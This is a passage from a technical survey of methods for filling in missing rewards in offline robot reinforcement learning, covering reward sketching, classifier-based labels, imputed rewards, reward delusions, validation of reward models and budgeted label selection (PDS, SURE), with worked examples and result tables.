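The most direct way to supply missing rewards is to have people watch part of the log and either score every step of an episode or mark only whether the episode succeeded. *Grana* (2026), a paper on reward models for long robot tasks, compared several kinds of annotation using 12 annotators and 100 recorded episodes. Numerical scoring took 2.6 minutes per minute of video, and reviewers accepted 76% of the annotations. Marking only where each subtask starts and ends took 1.1 minutes, and reviewers accepted 96%. When annotators also marked the quality of the actions, the time rose to 1.5 minutes and acceptance fell to 90%.

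A success mark should be cheaper still if the last frame shows the outcome, as it does with a banana on a stack.

### Reward sketching

People can give step-by-step values more quickly by drawing progress curves, as Cabi and colleagues had them do. The curves run from 0 to 1, and people draw the curve inside a green band at the top for frames in which the task is complete. One person can label hundreds of frames per minute this way.

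The obvious next step would be regression, which trains a network to predict the height of the curve. But annotators who agree on which moments of an episode are better often draw their curves at different heights. If one person puts a firm grasp at 0.4 and another puts it at 0.6, regression pulls the prediction towards 0.5 and treats the disagreement as error. Cabi and colleagues therefore train the network mainly to put frames from the same episode in the right order. For two such frames $x_t$ and $x_q$, with sketched values $s$ and predicted rewards $r$, the ranking loss is

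$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}=\max\{0,\ r(x_t)-r(x_q)+\mu_r\}\;\mathbb{1}[s(x_q)-s(x_t)>\mu_s],\qquad \mu_s=0.2,\ \mu_r=0.1 .$$

Suppose the sketch gives two frames rewards of 0.3 and 0.8, and the network predicts 0.50 and 0.55. The sketched gap of 0.5 exceeds the threshold of 0.2, so the pair counts toward the loss. The network ranks the frames correctly, but its predictions differ by only 0.05, which is less than the required margin of 0.1, so the loss is $0.50-0.55+0.10=0.05$. The loss reaches zero once the second prediction exceeds the first by 0.1, wherever the two lie on the scale. A pair sketched at 0.3 and 0.4 would add nothing to the loss, because a difference that small may be a drawing error.

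Ranking within episodes never compares one episode with another, so the best frame of a failed attempt could get as high a reward as a finished stack. A second hinge loss ties the scale to success:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{success}}=\max\{0,\ 0.9-r(x)\}\,\mathbb{1}[s(x)>0.85]+\max\{0,\ r(x)-0.7\}\,\mathbb{1}[s(x)<0.85].$$

Frames sketched above 0.85 should get a predicted reward of at least 0.9, and all others at most 0.7. In the example, both frames lie below 0.85 and both predictions lie below 0.7, so the success loss is zero. If the annotator had drawn the better frame at 0.9, its prediction of 0.55 would give a loss of 0.35. The total loss multiplies the success term by 10, so this error would contribute 3.5, compared with 0.05 for the ranking error. The network therefore learns mainly to recognise success, while the ranking term teaches it how reward increases in the frames before success.

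Sketching suits tasks in which a person can reliably compare two moments. Cabi and colleagues expect it to work badly when speed matters or the motion repeats, as in walking.

### Relabelling the stored robot data

The experiments used a real robot arm above a basket of objects. For the tasks with rigid objects, the dataset held about 37,900 episodes, or 193 hours, collected by people operating the arm, by learned policies, and by a script that moved the gripper at random. People sketched rewards for 894 episodes of lifting a green object and 1,201 of stacking it on a red one. The reward model then scored the whole dataset, and the policy trained on the scored episodes, with a quarter of each batch reserved for data from the target task.

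The table gives success rates (%) on the real robot. The hard condition used more varied green objects and smaller red ones, and the unseen condition used green objects absent from the training data.

| Policy's training data | Lift: normal | Lift: hard | Lift: unseen | Stack: normal | Stack: hard | Stack: unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole store | 80 | 80 | 50 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Without random motion | 80 | 70 | 20 | 50 | 30 | 30 |
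| Target task only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Each condition had ten starting positions, so a difference of 10 points may be due to a single trial. The drop in the last row is far too large to be due to one trial. On another task, lifting a cloth, 585 sketches led to success in 74% of 50 trials.

All three rows use the same reward model, so the differences between them reflect the value of the relabelled data rather than the quality of the model. The extra data may also have helped in a way unrelated to rewards, by reducing extrapolation error. This error is a particular risk with narrow data, and Cabi and colleagues used an actor-critic algorithm that does not correct for it. They suggest that the diversity of the data was essential. Still, the reward model made the extra data usable, because those episodes had no recorded lifting or stacking scores.

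### Rewarding every step of a success

When the only annotations mark which episodes succeeded, the simplest choice is to reward every step of a successful episode. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019) proposed this for online imitation learning in *SQIL*. Their agent receives a reward of 1 for each demonstrated transition and 0 for each transition it collects itself, and every training batch contains equal numbers of both. Value spreads backwards from the demonstrated states, which gives the agent an incentive, absent in behaviour cloning, to return to them after a mistake. Reddy and colleagues show that the method closely resembles behaviour cloning with an added penalty for values that are inconsistent with the environment's transitions.

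As the online agent improves, more and more expert-like transitions enter its memory with a reward of 0. The offline version used by Konyushkova and colleagues has this problem from the start, because they put each successful episode into the demonstration set with probability 1/16. Roughly 15 out of 16 successes therefore stayed in the unlabelled set and got a reward of 0 throughout.

The demonstrations contain the opposite error. Episodes in this log end 20 steps after the robot solves the task. If the robot solves it at step 150, flat labels give reward on about 150 steps before the task is solved, and only the last 20 steps are labeled correctly.

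ORIL, the method of *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, uses the same flat labels to train a classifier. With $\mathcal{D}_E$ for the demonstrations and $\mathcal{D}_U$ for the unlabelled episodes, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}_E}[-\log R(s)]+\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}_U}[-\log(1-R(s))].$$

A network that memorised its training data would reproduce the flat labels. If it cannot memorise them, it has to give similar states similar rewards, and a successful grasp in an unlabelled episode then scores well because it looks like those in the demonstrations. ORIL discourages memorising by randomly distorting the images and keeping half of the unlabelled episodes out of reward training.

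It can also correct for the hidden successes through positive-unlabelled learning, which treats the unlabelled set as a mixture of successes and failures. If $\eta$ is the assumed share of success, the loss becomes

$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_E}[-\log R(s)]+\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_U}[-\log(1-R(s))]-\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_E}[-\log(1-R(s))].$$

The last term subtracts the part of the unlabelled loss expected to come from hidden successes. If a state makes up 10% of demonstration steps and 5% of unlabelled steps, its best prediction under the flat loss is $0.10/(0.10+0.05)=0.67$. With $\eta=0.5$, the value used in the experiments, hidden successes alone should put this state in $0.5\times10\%=5\%$ of unlabelled steps. That accounts for all of its appearances there, so the best prediction rises to 1. A state that makes up 10% of both sets gets 0.5 under either loss.

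An alternative correction, TRAIL, uses the fact that the first moments of an episode show no skill. If the classifier gives the first ten observations of demonstrations a higher average reward than the first ten of other episodes, its rewards must depend on something irrelevant, such as the lighting. Training then reverses the loss on those observations.

These are the returns on two simulated arm tasks, out of a possible 400:

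| Method | Slide | Stack banana |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning the demonstrations | 181 | 129 |
| Cloning all episodes | 103 | 210 |
| Flat labels, no reward model | 58 | 208 |
| Classifier, no correction | 173 | 232 |
| Classifier with positive-unlabelled learning | 214 | 257 |
| Classifier with TRAIL | 224 | 178 |
| True rewards | 312 | 300 |

On the sliding task, a classifier without either correction did slightly worse than cloning the demonstrations. Positive-unlabelled learning beat cloning on both tasks, reaching 69% of the true-reward score on sliding and 86% on stacking. TRAIL was the best on one task but did poorly on the other. The demonstrations came from episodes in which at least half the steps earned a true reward, so flat labels were more accurate than they would be for episodes that end soon after success.

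ORIL was also less affected than cloning by poor data. When a walking robot's dataset was doubled with episodes from weak policies, ORIL's score barely changed, from 829 to 836, while the score for cloning all the data fell from 396 to 248. On a simulated humanoid, however, ORIL's score fell by 27%.

### Time-guided labels and refinement

Success usually comes late in an episode, so Konyushkova and colleagues' time-guided reward (TGR) labels the steps of a demonstration 0 up to a time $t_0$ and 1 afterwards. Every step of an unlabelled episode still gets 0, and a classifier then trains on these labels.

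All demonstrations share one $t_0$, so the labels remain rough. With $t_0=100$, the demonstration that succeeds at step 150 has 50 false rewards instead of 150. But a quick demonstration that succeeds at step 60 and ends at step 80 gets no reward.

The refined version, TGR-i, replaces these labels with the predictions of other classifiers:

1. Split the demonstrations and the unlabelled episodes at random into halves A and B.
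2. Train one classifier on the time-guided labels of A and another on those of B.
3. Let A's classifier score the episodes in B, and B's classifier score those in A.
4. Train new classifiers on these scores, then repeat the exchange.

At round $i$ the new classifier for half A minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}^A}\big[-R^B_{i-1}(s)\log R^A_i(s)-(1-R^B_{i-1}(s))\log(1-R^A_i(s))\big].$$

Without the exchange, a classifier would score its own training episodes and could return the labels it had memorised. B's classifier was not trained on the false labels in A, so it has to score a quick success there by its appearance. Both classifiers can still learn a mistake that the two halves share. If the gripper hovers above the stack late in most demonstrations, for example, both may learn to reward hovering.

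For step labels, Konyushkova and colleagues compare two losses. The supervised one is ordinary cross-entropy on the annotated demonstrations. The semi-supervised one adds the unlabelled episodes, again with a label of 0:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}_E}\big[-\bar r\log R(s)-(1-\bar r)\log(1-R(s))\big]+\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}_U}\big[-\log(1-R(s))\big],$$

where $\bar r$ is the annotated reward, 0 or 1. The added term contains false zeros, but it shows the network many failures, and a model trained only on successful episodes sees few states that look nearly right and are wrong.

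### Results on the four arm tasks

The table shows how many annotated episodes each method used, along with a separate validation set for choosing between reward models.

| Task | Success-marked episodes | Step-labelled episodes | Validation episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put into box | 181 | 28 | 89 |
| Insert | 199 | 16 | 101 |
| Slide | 206 | 19 | 76 |
| Stack banana | 371 | 47 | 59 |

Behaviour cloning on the successful episodes scored one third to two thirds as high as the same offline algorithm did with true rewards. Flat labels without a reward model worked well for the box but did worse than cloning on insertion and sliding. ORIL clearly outperformed cloning. TGR-i was among the best methods on all four tasks and came close to the true-reward score on several.

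The supervised model trained on step labels gave erratic results, sometimes no better than behavioural cloning. Adding the unlabelled episodes brought the policy close to the score it reaches with the true reward, and giving this model eight times as many step labels made little difference. Konyushkova and colleagues conclude that step labels are unnecessary with 200 to 300 successful episodes but worth collecting with only 20 to 50.

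That comparison leaves out the validation set, which is larger than the step-labelled training set on every task. For insertion, the step-labelled training set had 16 episodes and the validation set had 101. The validation measures need a label for every step, so even the methods that train only on success marks used step labels to choose their settings. The published curves also show the best of several policies whose reward models scored highest on different validation measures, and picking the best policy requires the true reward. The results show what these methods can achieve with good model selection, and a user with only 16 annotated episodes should expect worse results.

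### Success marks on every episode

If people mark the outcome of every episode, a formula can replace the reward model. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, trained a large robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction as input. Their reward for an episode ending at step $T$ is

$$r_t=\begin{cases}0 & t=T,\ \text{success}\\ -C_{\text{fail}} & t=T,\ \text{failure}\\ -1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

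The return from any moment of a successful episode is then minus the number of steps left. The large penalty $C_{\text{fail}}$ stops the policy from learning to fail quickly. A value network learns to predict these returns from the images, so it can largely serve as a progress model. Its prediction falls when the robot fumbles, even though nobody labeled the fumble. The policy then trains on all the recorded actions, each with an added input that indicates whether the action was clearly better than expected. At run time, the user sets that input to "positive".

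On folding T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 episodes raised the number of successful folds per hour by 50%. In a stricter test that required the collar to face up, two rounds of 600 episodes gave a 97% success rate. The robots collected new episodes between rounds, so the gains come from both the new data and the labels. Amin and colleagues note that people still have to judge outcomes, correct mistakes and reset the scene.

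### Filling in numerical rewards

The arm's reward is 0 or 1, but a running robot may earn a different amount at every step. If a sensor or simulator has recorded some of these amounts, their scale is consistent and plain regression is appropriate. Romeo and Bagdanov (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Imputed Rewards*, kept the rewards of only 1% of the transitions in nine D4RL locomotion datasets. They trained a small network on that 1% with a squared-error loss, then used it to fill in the rest. The average scores were:

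| Training data | TD3+BC | IQL |
|---|---|---|
| The labelled 1% alone | 9.2 | 11.5 |
| All transitions, 99% of rewards predicted | 68.5 | 48.8 |
| All transitions, true rewards | 75.3 | 77.0 |

Most of the apparent gain from the first row to the second could come from having a hundred times as many transitions. On the full datasets, IQL with predicted rewards did slightly worse than behaviour cloning, which averaged 51.8. On the hopper's medium-expert data, IQL scored 22.9 and cloning scored 52.5. The evidence for the reward model comes from TD3+BC, especially on the mixed medium-replay data, where the two-legged walker scored 69.2 with predicted rewards and 26.0 with cloning. Romeo and Bagdanov did not report a zero-reward control on the full datasets.

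Qu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Transductive Reward Inference on Graph*, infer the missing values from similar transitions. Each state-action pair is a node in a graph, and the weight $W_{ij}$ says how strongly the reward of pair $j$ influences that of pair $i$. The weights depend on separate distances for each part of the state and action, such as joint angles, height and speed, because two states can look alike overall and differ in the one quantity that earns the reward. A network learns how to combine these distances by predicting each known reward from the other known rewards. The unknown rewards $R_U$ then follow from repeating

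$$R_U\leftarrow W_{UU}R_U+W_{UL}R_L,\qquad\text{which converges to}\qquad R_U=(I-W_{UU})^{-1}W_{UL}R_L .$$

Here $R_L$ holds the known rewards, $W_{UL}$ the weights from labelled to unlabelled pairs, and $W_{UU}$ the weights among unlabelled pairs. Suppose an unlabelled pair A has weight 0.6 on a labelled pair with reward 1 and weight 0.4 on another unlabelled pair, B. B has weight 0.5 on A and 0.5 on a labelled pair with reward 0. Their rewards then satisfy $a=0.6+0.4b$ and $b=0.5a$, which gives $a=0.75$ and $b=0.375$. Because B resembles A, it gets a positive reward even though its only labelled neighbour has reward 0.

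The weights of each pair sum to 1, so every inferred reward is an average of known ones and can never exceed the highest label. If none of the labelled transitions shows the task completed, the method will give completion too low a reward. A regression network might extrapolate to a higher reward, though not necessarily the correct one.

With CRR as the offline algorithm, the graph method had the highest return on 36 of 41 simulated Meta-World tasks. Many of the margins were small, but on a hand-insertion task it scored 4,016 and the best alternative scored 443. Using one distance for the whole state and one for the whole action, instead of separate distances for their parts, cut the score on a hammering task from 4,532 to 1,034, so the separate distances matter. The comparison with the method that Qu and colleagues call TGR is less informative, because their version combines step labels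 with zeros for all unlabelled data. This suits a reward that is usually 0, but here the labelled pairs were a random sample with continuous rewards, so most of those zeros were wrong.

### Progress labels for long tasks

The problem with TGR's shared $t_0$ recurs in household tasks, because episodes can reach the same stage at very different times. *SARM* (Chen, Yu et al., 2025) studied a two-armed robot folding T-shirts. If progress is labelled as the fraction of the episode that has passed, a fully flattened shirt can get any label from 0.2 to 0.8, depending on how long the flattening took.

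They had people mark the boundaries between subtasks instead. If $\bar\alpha_k$ is the average share of an episode that subtask $k$ takes up, and $\tau_t$ runs from 0 to 1 within the subtask, the label is

$$y_t=\sum_{j<k}\bar\alpha_j+\bar\alpha_k\,\tau_t .$$

Suppose flattening takes half of an average episode and folding takes 40%. A frame halfway through the folding then gets $0.5+0.4\times0.5=0.7$, whether the flattening took ten seconds or two minutes.

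The reward model trained on these labels weights the examples for behaviour cloning, giving more weight to actions followed by more progress. There is no critic, so the experiment tests reward labels without full offline reinforcement learning. The policy folded a crumpled shirt in 8 of 12 trials. Plain cloning never succeeded, either on the same 200 hours of data or on the fastest 20 hours. With a reward model trained by an earlier method, ReWiND, the weighted policy succeeded in 3 of 12 trials.

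### Reward delusions

A reward model can give high rewards to unwanted behaviour. Cabi and colleagues call these mistakes delusions, and their early policies often exploited them. In the first round, people had sketched rewards only for demonstrations, so the model's training data contained little of the behaviour that a bad policy produces.

To correct a delusion, an annotator sketches rewards for some of the episodes where it appears. The experimenters then retrain the reward model, relabel the data and train a new policy, usually repeating this two or three times per task. In the stacking task, the first agent picked up the green block and dropped it, the second tried to stack it, and the third succeeded. Each agent also had more data than the one before, so the improvement is not all due to better rewards.

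This repair requires running the policy on the robot, so the procedure as a whole is not offline, even though each round of training is. Someone who cannot run the policy can still check the log for falsely high rewards, because the reward model scores only recorded steps. Watching the steps with the highest predicted rewards should reveal errors such as a full reward for a banana hovering above the stack. It won't reveal errors that appear only when the critic generalises to actions outside the data. Sketching rewards for the episodes where something went wrong is one way to choose what to label. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) treats this choice as selection under a fixed labelling budget.

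Recent reward models, trained on far more video, make the same kind of mistake. *Event2Reward* (2026) describes models that predict steady progress while the robot is stuck or undoing its work. This follows from training on successful demonstrations, in which later frames nearly always show more progress. The paper's model is also trained on failed and clumsy executions, with labels for whether progress rises or falls. After 30 minutes of training on real robots, average success on precise insertion was 60.0% with this model and 37.8% with the next-best reward model.

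Chen and colleagues found that ordinary validation can fail to detect that a model has become too optimistic. They normally include some training clips that end with frames in reverse order, to show progress being lost. Training without those clips slightly lowered the error on held-out demonstrations, from 0.009 to 0.008. But the resulting model correctly classified only 30 of 36 real robot attempts as successes, partial successes or failures, compared with 35 for the normal model. The demonstrations contained no deliberate failures, so testing on them could not reveal the excess optimism.

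### Choosing and validating a reward model

When success is rare, accuracy is a poor guide. Suppose 500 of 10,000 validation steps are successes. A model that predicts failure everywhere is 95% accurate and useless. Another model flags 400 steps, of which 300 are real successes. Its accuracy is 97%, hardly better, but three other measures describe it more usefully:

- Precision is the share of flagged steps that are real successes, here $300/400=0.75$.
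- The F-score combines precision with recall, the share of successes found. Recall is $300/500=0.6$, so the F-score is $2\times0.75\times0.6/(0.75+0.6)=0.67$.
- The area under the precision-recall curve summarises precision over all possible thresholds for flagging a step.

Precision is especially important because policy learning favours actions whose rewards are overestimated. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) also recommends high precision, with enough recall that the policy still has rewards to learn from.

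Konyushkova and colleagues compared all three measures with the return of the policies trained on each reward model. Reward models with very high scores reliably produced good policies. Below that level, the measures correlated with the return but could not be used to pick the best model in advance, and on the insertion task some ORIL models with low scores still led to good policies. Offline learning can evidently tolerate some reward errors, but this depends on the algorithm, since D4PG learned almost nothing from a predicted reward that worked well with CRR.

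One reason is that the measures count every wrong step equally. Rewarding the last few steps before an insertion contradicts the labels but is harmless, because the policy has to pass through those steps to succeed. The same number of wrong steps may ruin the policy if the reward goes to a peg resting beside the hole.

Later studies found similar results. *RoboReward* (2026) trained policies with reward models saved at different stages of their training, and the models with lower error on held-out episodes tended to produce better policies. *Robometer* (2026) found that reward models that did better on its measures also produced better policies on two simulated tasks. Such comparisons include clearly weak models, which makes a correlation easier to find. For language models, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that more accurate reward models generally produce better policies,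 but that models of similar accuracy can produce policies of quite different quality. Held-out scores are therefore useful for rejecting bad reward models but much less useful for ranking the rest. Refinement helps by making a poor choice less harmful. In the arm experiments, TGR-i's later rounds barely improved the best policies but brought those from weaker settings closer to them.

The choice of validation episodes also matters, because a policy trained on the new rewards will make mistakes that the demonstrators never made. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (2026) tests its reward model on 250 episodes from two policies that supplied none of the failures used in training. The test checks whether the model ranks these episodes in the same order as partial-credit scores given by people.

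None of these checks measures how well the policy performs, and the reward model cannot measure it either. If 20 policies all have a true success rate of 0.5, and the reward model's estimate for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest estimate will be about 0.69 on average. Choosing the policy with the highest estimate then appears to raise the success rate by about 0.19, when it does not raise it at all. Training makes this worse, because it searches through far more than 20 policies and moves towards those the model overrates. Estimating the policy's value from the log does not solve the problem, since most of the rewards in that estimate come from the same model.

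Cabi and colleagues avoided this circularity by running their final policies on the physical robot and having a person judge whether each attempt succeeded. Even then, a good policy does not prove that the reward model is accurate, as the survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) also points out.

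## Choosing which transitions to label

Someone who can obtain only $B$ reward labels for a fixed dataset must choose which transitions to label. The usefulness of a label depends on how the learner uses it. If the labels train a reward model, each label also changes the predicted rewards of similar transitions. If the learner uses only the labelled rewards, with zeros everywhere else as in UDS, a label affects only its own state, and a label of zero changes nothing. People who compare recorded clips instead of scoring steps face a similar choice.

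### Reward models that err on the low side

Knowing where a reward model is unreliable helps in choosing which transitions to label. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023) measure this unreliability in *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, as part of a method called Provable Data Sharing (PDS). They describe each state-action pair by a vector $\phi(s,a)$ of $d$ features and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of these features, $\phi(s,a)^\top\theta$. They also assume that the probabilities of the next states are linear in the features. Together, these assumptions make the problem a linear Markov decision process (linear MDP).

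Ridge regression estimates the weights from the labelled transitions, with a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights:

$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta\sum_{i}\big(\phi(s_i,a_i)^\top\theta-r_i\big)^2+\lambda\|\theta\|^2 .$$

The uncertainty of a predicted reward is

$$\sigma(s,a)=\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi(s,a)},\qquad \Lambda=\lambda I+\sum_i\phi(s_i,a_i)\phi(s_i,a_i)^\top .$$

It is small when many labelled transitions have similar features. The labels' values do not enter the formula, so one can calculate how much a new label would reduce the uncertainty before anyone provides it. PDS then subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty from the prediction and replaces negative results with zero:

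$$\tilde r(s,a)=\max\{\phi(s,a)^\top\hat\theta-\alpha\,\sigma(s,a),\,0\}.$$

One-hot features make this easy to work out by hand. Each state-action pair has its own position in the vector, with a 1 there and 0 elsewhere. With $\lambda=1$ and $n$ labels on a pair, the ridge estimate is the sum of its labels divided by $1+n$, and the uncertainty is $1/\sqrt{1+n}$. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1 and $\alpha=1$:

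| Pair | True average reward | Labels | Ridge estimate | Uncertainty | Pessimistic reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 3, all of them 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.7 | 15, of which 10 are 1 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.2 | none | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

The ridge estimate ranks A above B because of three lucky labels, and subtracting the uncertainty corrects the order. C gets a reward of zero, as it would under UDS. If several pairs shared features, C could instead get a positive reward from labels on similar pairs.

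A reward estimate $\tilde r$ that is never too high is useful because training favors actions whose rewards are overestimated. If $\tilde r$ is at most the true reward everywhere, every policy's return under $\tilde r$ is at most its true return. A pessimistic offline algorithm also keeps its value estimates low, so the learned policy's true return is at least as high as the algorithm's estimate. Unlabelled transitions can then improve the estimates of where actions lead without adding overestimated rewards. The remaining risk is that $\tilde r$ underestimates a good policy's return.

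Hu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the learned policy's return falls short of the best possible by at most

$$\underbrace{\frac{2c\,r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{d^3\zeta_1}{N_0C_0+N_1C_1}}}_{\text{error about transitions}}+\underbrace{\frac{4\,r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d^2\zeta_2}{N_0C_0}}}_{\text{error about rewards}} .$$

Here $N_0$ and $N_1$ are the numbers of labelled and unlabelled transitions, and $C_0$ and $C_1$ measure how well each set covers what an optimal policy does. The largest possible reward is $r_{\max}$, $c$ is a constant, and $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$ grow only logarithmically. If $N_1C_1$ is 99 times $N_0C_0$, the unlabelled data cut the error about transitions to a tenth but don't change the error about rewards, which only more or better labels reduce.

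The guarantee requires a large $\alpha$. For the three pairs above, the formula in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* gives an $\alpha$ of about 2.7 at 90% confidence, which would set all three rewards to zero. The practical version of PDS is less strict. It trains ten reward networks, takes their lowest prediction, and subtracts $k$ times the standard deviation of their predictions. The multiplier $k$ is 25 times the relative drop in average predicted reward from the labelled to the unlabelled data. A drop from 1.0 to 0.8 gives $k=5$, and no drop gives $k=0$. The networks can still all make the same error, in which case their predictions are similar and the penalty is small.

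Hu and colleagues tested PDS with IQL. These are some of their scores with 50,000 labelled and 100,000 unlabelled transitions:

| Robot, labelled / unlabelled data | UDS | Plain reward model | PDS | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper, medium / medium | 58.7 | 64.8 | 73.9 | 66.3 |
| hopper, expert / random | 53.3 | 27.9 | 42.7 | 18.1 |
| hopper, random / expert | 4.3 | 84.7 | 92.3 | 40.1 |
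| walker, expert / random | 25.7 | 2.7 | 39.5 | 22.6 |
| walker, random / expert | 0.4 | 95.3 | 101.4 | 15.8 |

PDS scored higher than the plain reward model in every row, but it also scored higher than the true rewards, by 86 points in the last row. More accurate rewards cannot explain that, and these robots are among those that can do well even when trained on wrong rewards. The results on the Meta-World door and drawer tasks are more believable. PDS averaged 119 on them, compared with 113 for the true rewards, 106 for the plain model and 57 for UDS.

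An ablation suggests that subtracting the penalty matters more than having ten networks. With expert labels and random unlabelled data, ten networks without the penalty scored 18.9 on the walker, while PDS scored 77.6. But PDS scored only 39.5 on the same data in the main results, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

The linear assumption is also inflexible and rarely met in practice, according to Lai, Chang and Wu (2024) in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They replace linear regression with kernel ridge regression, which predicts a pair's reward from its similarity to labelled pairs. Their bound separates an error that depends on the labelled data from one that unlabelled data can reduce.

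### When only the labelled rewards reach the learner

*Which Rewards Matter?* (Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) studies which transitions to label when no reward model is used. Its rules select $B$ states, and every recorded transition that starts in one of those states gets its true reward. All other rewards are set to zero, and Q-learning trains on the resulting data.

Three of the rules need no feedback on how good the resulting policies are:

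- Visitation sampling favours states that occur often in the data.
- Uniform sampling gives every state the same chance.
- Guided sampling starts out like visitation sampling, then increasingly picks states that lead in one step to the state with the highest current value.

Other rules can use an evaluator, which returns the true expected return of any policy. Brute force tries every possible set of states. Choosing 25 of 50 states this way requires evaluating about 126 trillion sets, which would take roughly 120,000 years at 2,000 evaluations a minute. A greedy rule repeatedly adds the state that raises the return most, and needs at most 950 evaluations for the same problem. It matched brute force on all six small tasks at every budget tested.

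The table shows average returns with labels on 30% of the states:

| Task | Greedy, with evaluator | Guided | Visitation | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | 8.0 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 4.6 |
| Tree | 17.8 | 12.8 | 11.8 | 10.3 |
| CliffWalk | −84 | −370 | −463 | −1,275 |
| FrozenLake | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| TwoRooms | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| TwoRooms with traps | 1.0 | −45.7 | −47.1 | −29.3 |

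None of the simple rules works best in every environment. Chaudhari and colleagues give two explanations for uniform sampling's success in TwoRooms. The better one is that random choice is more likely to include the goal, since guided sampling has nothing to guide it until some label reveals a reward. They also attribute the success partly to the doorway between the rooms, a rarely visited state that they say needs an early label, but the doorway's true reward is zero, so labelling it doesn't change the training data.

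The best sets of states to label included those that keep the agent on high-return paths and, in tasks where actions sometimes misfire, nearby states from which it can recover. States with penalties were also chosen early, partly because missing rewards are set to zero, which makes an unlabelled trap worth −100 look harmless.

The evaluator is hard to justify offline, because finding a policy's true return usually means running it. It also does not guarantee a better choice of what to label on larger problems. On Seaquest, a simplified video game, an evolutionary search that used 1,000 evaluations scored 9.2 with 30% of the states labelled, while guided sampling scored 14.4 without any evaluations.

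The data still limit what labels can achieve. On a simplified version of the game Breakout, a dataset with 30% expert and 70% random actions contained 26,255 distinct states, and guided labels on 15% of them gave a score of 16.3. A purely expert dataset had only 3,535 states, and labelling all of them gave 5.6. The mixed dataset used slightly more labels, about 3,900, but covered far more of the game. A purely random dataset had the most states, 99,254, but labelling all of them gave a score below 1.

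### Uncertainty where a good policy goes

*Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling*, by three of the same researchers, addresses the same problem but uses the labels to train a pessimistic reward model, as in PDS. Its method, Successor-Guided Uncertainty Reduction (SURE), starts from a bound on how much return the learned policy loses.

Let $J_r(\pi)$ be the return of policy $\pi$ under reward $r$, $\pi^*$ the best policy for the true reward, and $\hat\pi$ the learned policy. The loss splits into three parts:

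$$\big[J_r(\pi^*)-J_{\tilde r}(\pi^*)\big]+\big[J_{\tilde r}(\pi^*)-J_{\tilde r}(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[J_{\tilde r}(\hat\pi)-J_r(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The last part is at most zero, because $\tilde r$ never exceeds $r$. The middle part is the error of offline learning when $\tilde r$ is the reward, and the recorded transitions determine its bound, $\Gamma(\mathcal D)$. That leaves the amount by which $\tilde r$ underrates the best policy, which is at most $2\alpha\sigma$ at each step. Together these give

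$$J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\hat\pi)\ \le\ \Gamma(\mathcal D)+\frac{2\alpha}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi^*}}\big[\sigma(s,a)^2\big]},$$

where $d^{\pi^*}$ is the discounted frequency with which the best policy visits each pair. Labels cannot change $\Gamma(\mathcal D)$, so the budget should go towards reducing uncertainty where the best policy goes. The bound is more useful for comparing labels than for predicting the loss. For the three-pair example with $\gamma=0.99$, each pair needs about 36 labels before the uncertainty term falls below 100, which is the largest return possible.

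If the visit frequencies were known, the best next label would follow directly. With one-hot features, a pair that has $n$ labels and accounts for a share $p$ of the best policy's visits offers a reduction in average squared uncertainty of

$$p\Big(\frac{1}{1+n}-\frac{1}{2+n}\Big).$$

Suppose the shares are 65% for A, 25% for B and 10% for C. A label on A reduces the average by 0.033, one on B by 0.001 and one on C by 0.050. C should get the label, even though the best policy seldom goes there, because it has no labels yet.

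### Successor features and the SURE score

The best policy is unknown, so SURE uses the current one to estimate which transitions lead somewhere valuable. It does this with successor features, the discounted sum of the features that a policy can expect to encounter from a given pair onwards:

$$\psi^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\phi(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s,\ a_0=a\Big].$$

With one-hot features, the successor features $\psi$ are discounted counts of future visits. If the policy always goes from A to B to C and then stops, and $\gamma=0.9$, then $\psi(A)=(1,\,0.9,\,0.81)$. The dot product of $\psi(A)$ and C's feature vector is 0.81, so A gets credit for leading to C in two steps. Guided sampling would give credit only to B, which is one step from C.

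SURE labels 64 random transitions to begin with, then repeats these steps:

1. Fit the pessimistic reward model to all labels so far and use it to fill in the dataset's rewards.
2. Train a policy and critic on the result with an offline algorithm.
3. Take the transitions with the highest Q-values as targets, between 5 and 64 of them depending on the task.
4. Score each unlabelled transition by how strongly its successor features overlap with the targets' features, on average. Scale the positive scores to sum to 1, then mix them with the data's own visit frequencies in proportions of 90% to 10%. The result is the reachability $\rho(s,a)$.
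5. Label the 64 transitions with the highest values of

$$\rho(s,a)\,\frac{\sigma(s,a)^2}{1+\sigma(s,a)^2}.$$

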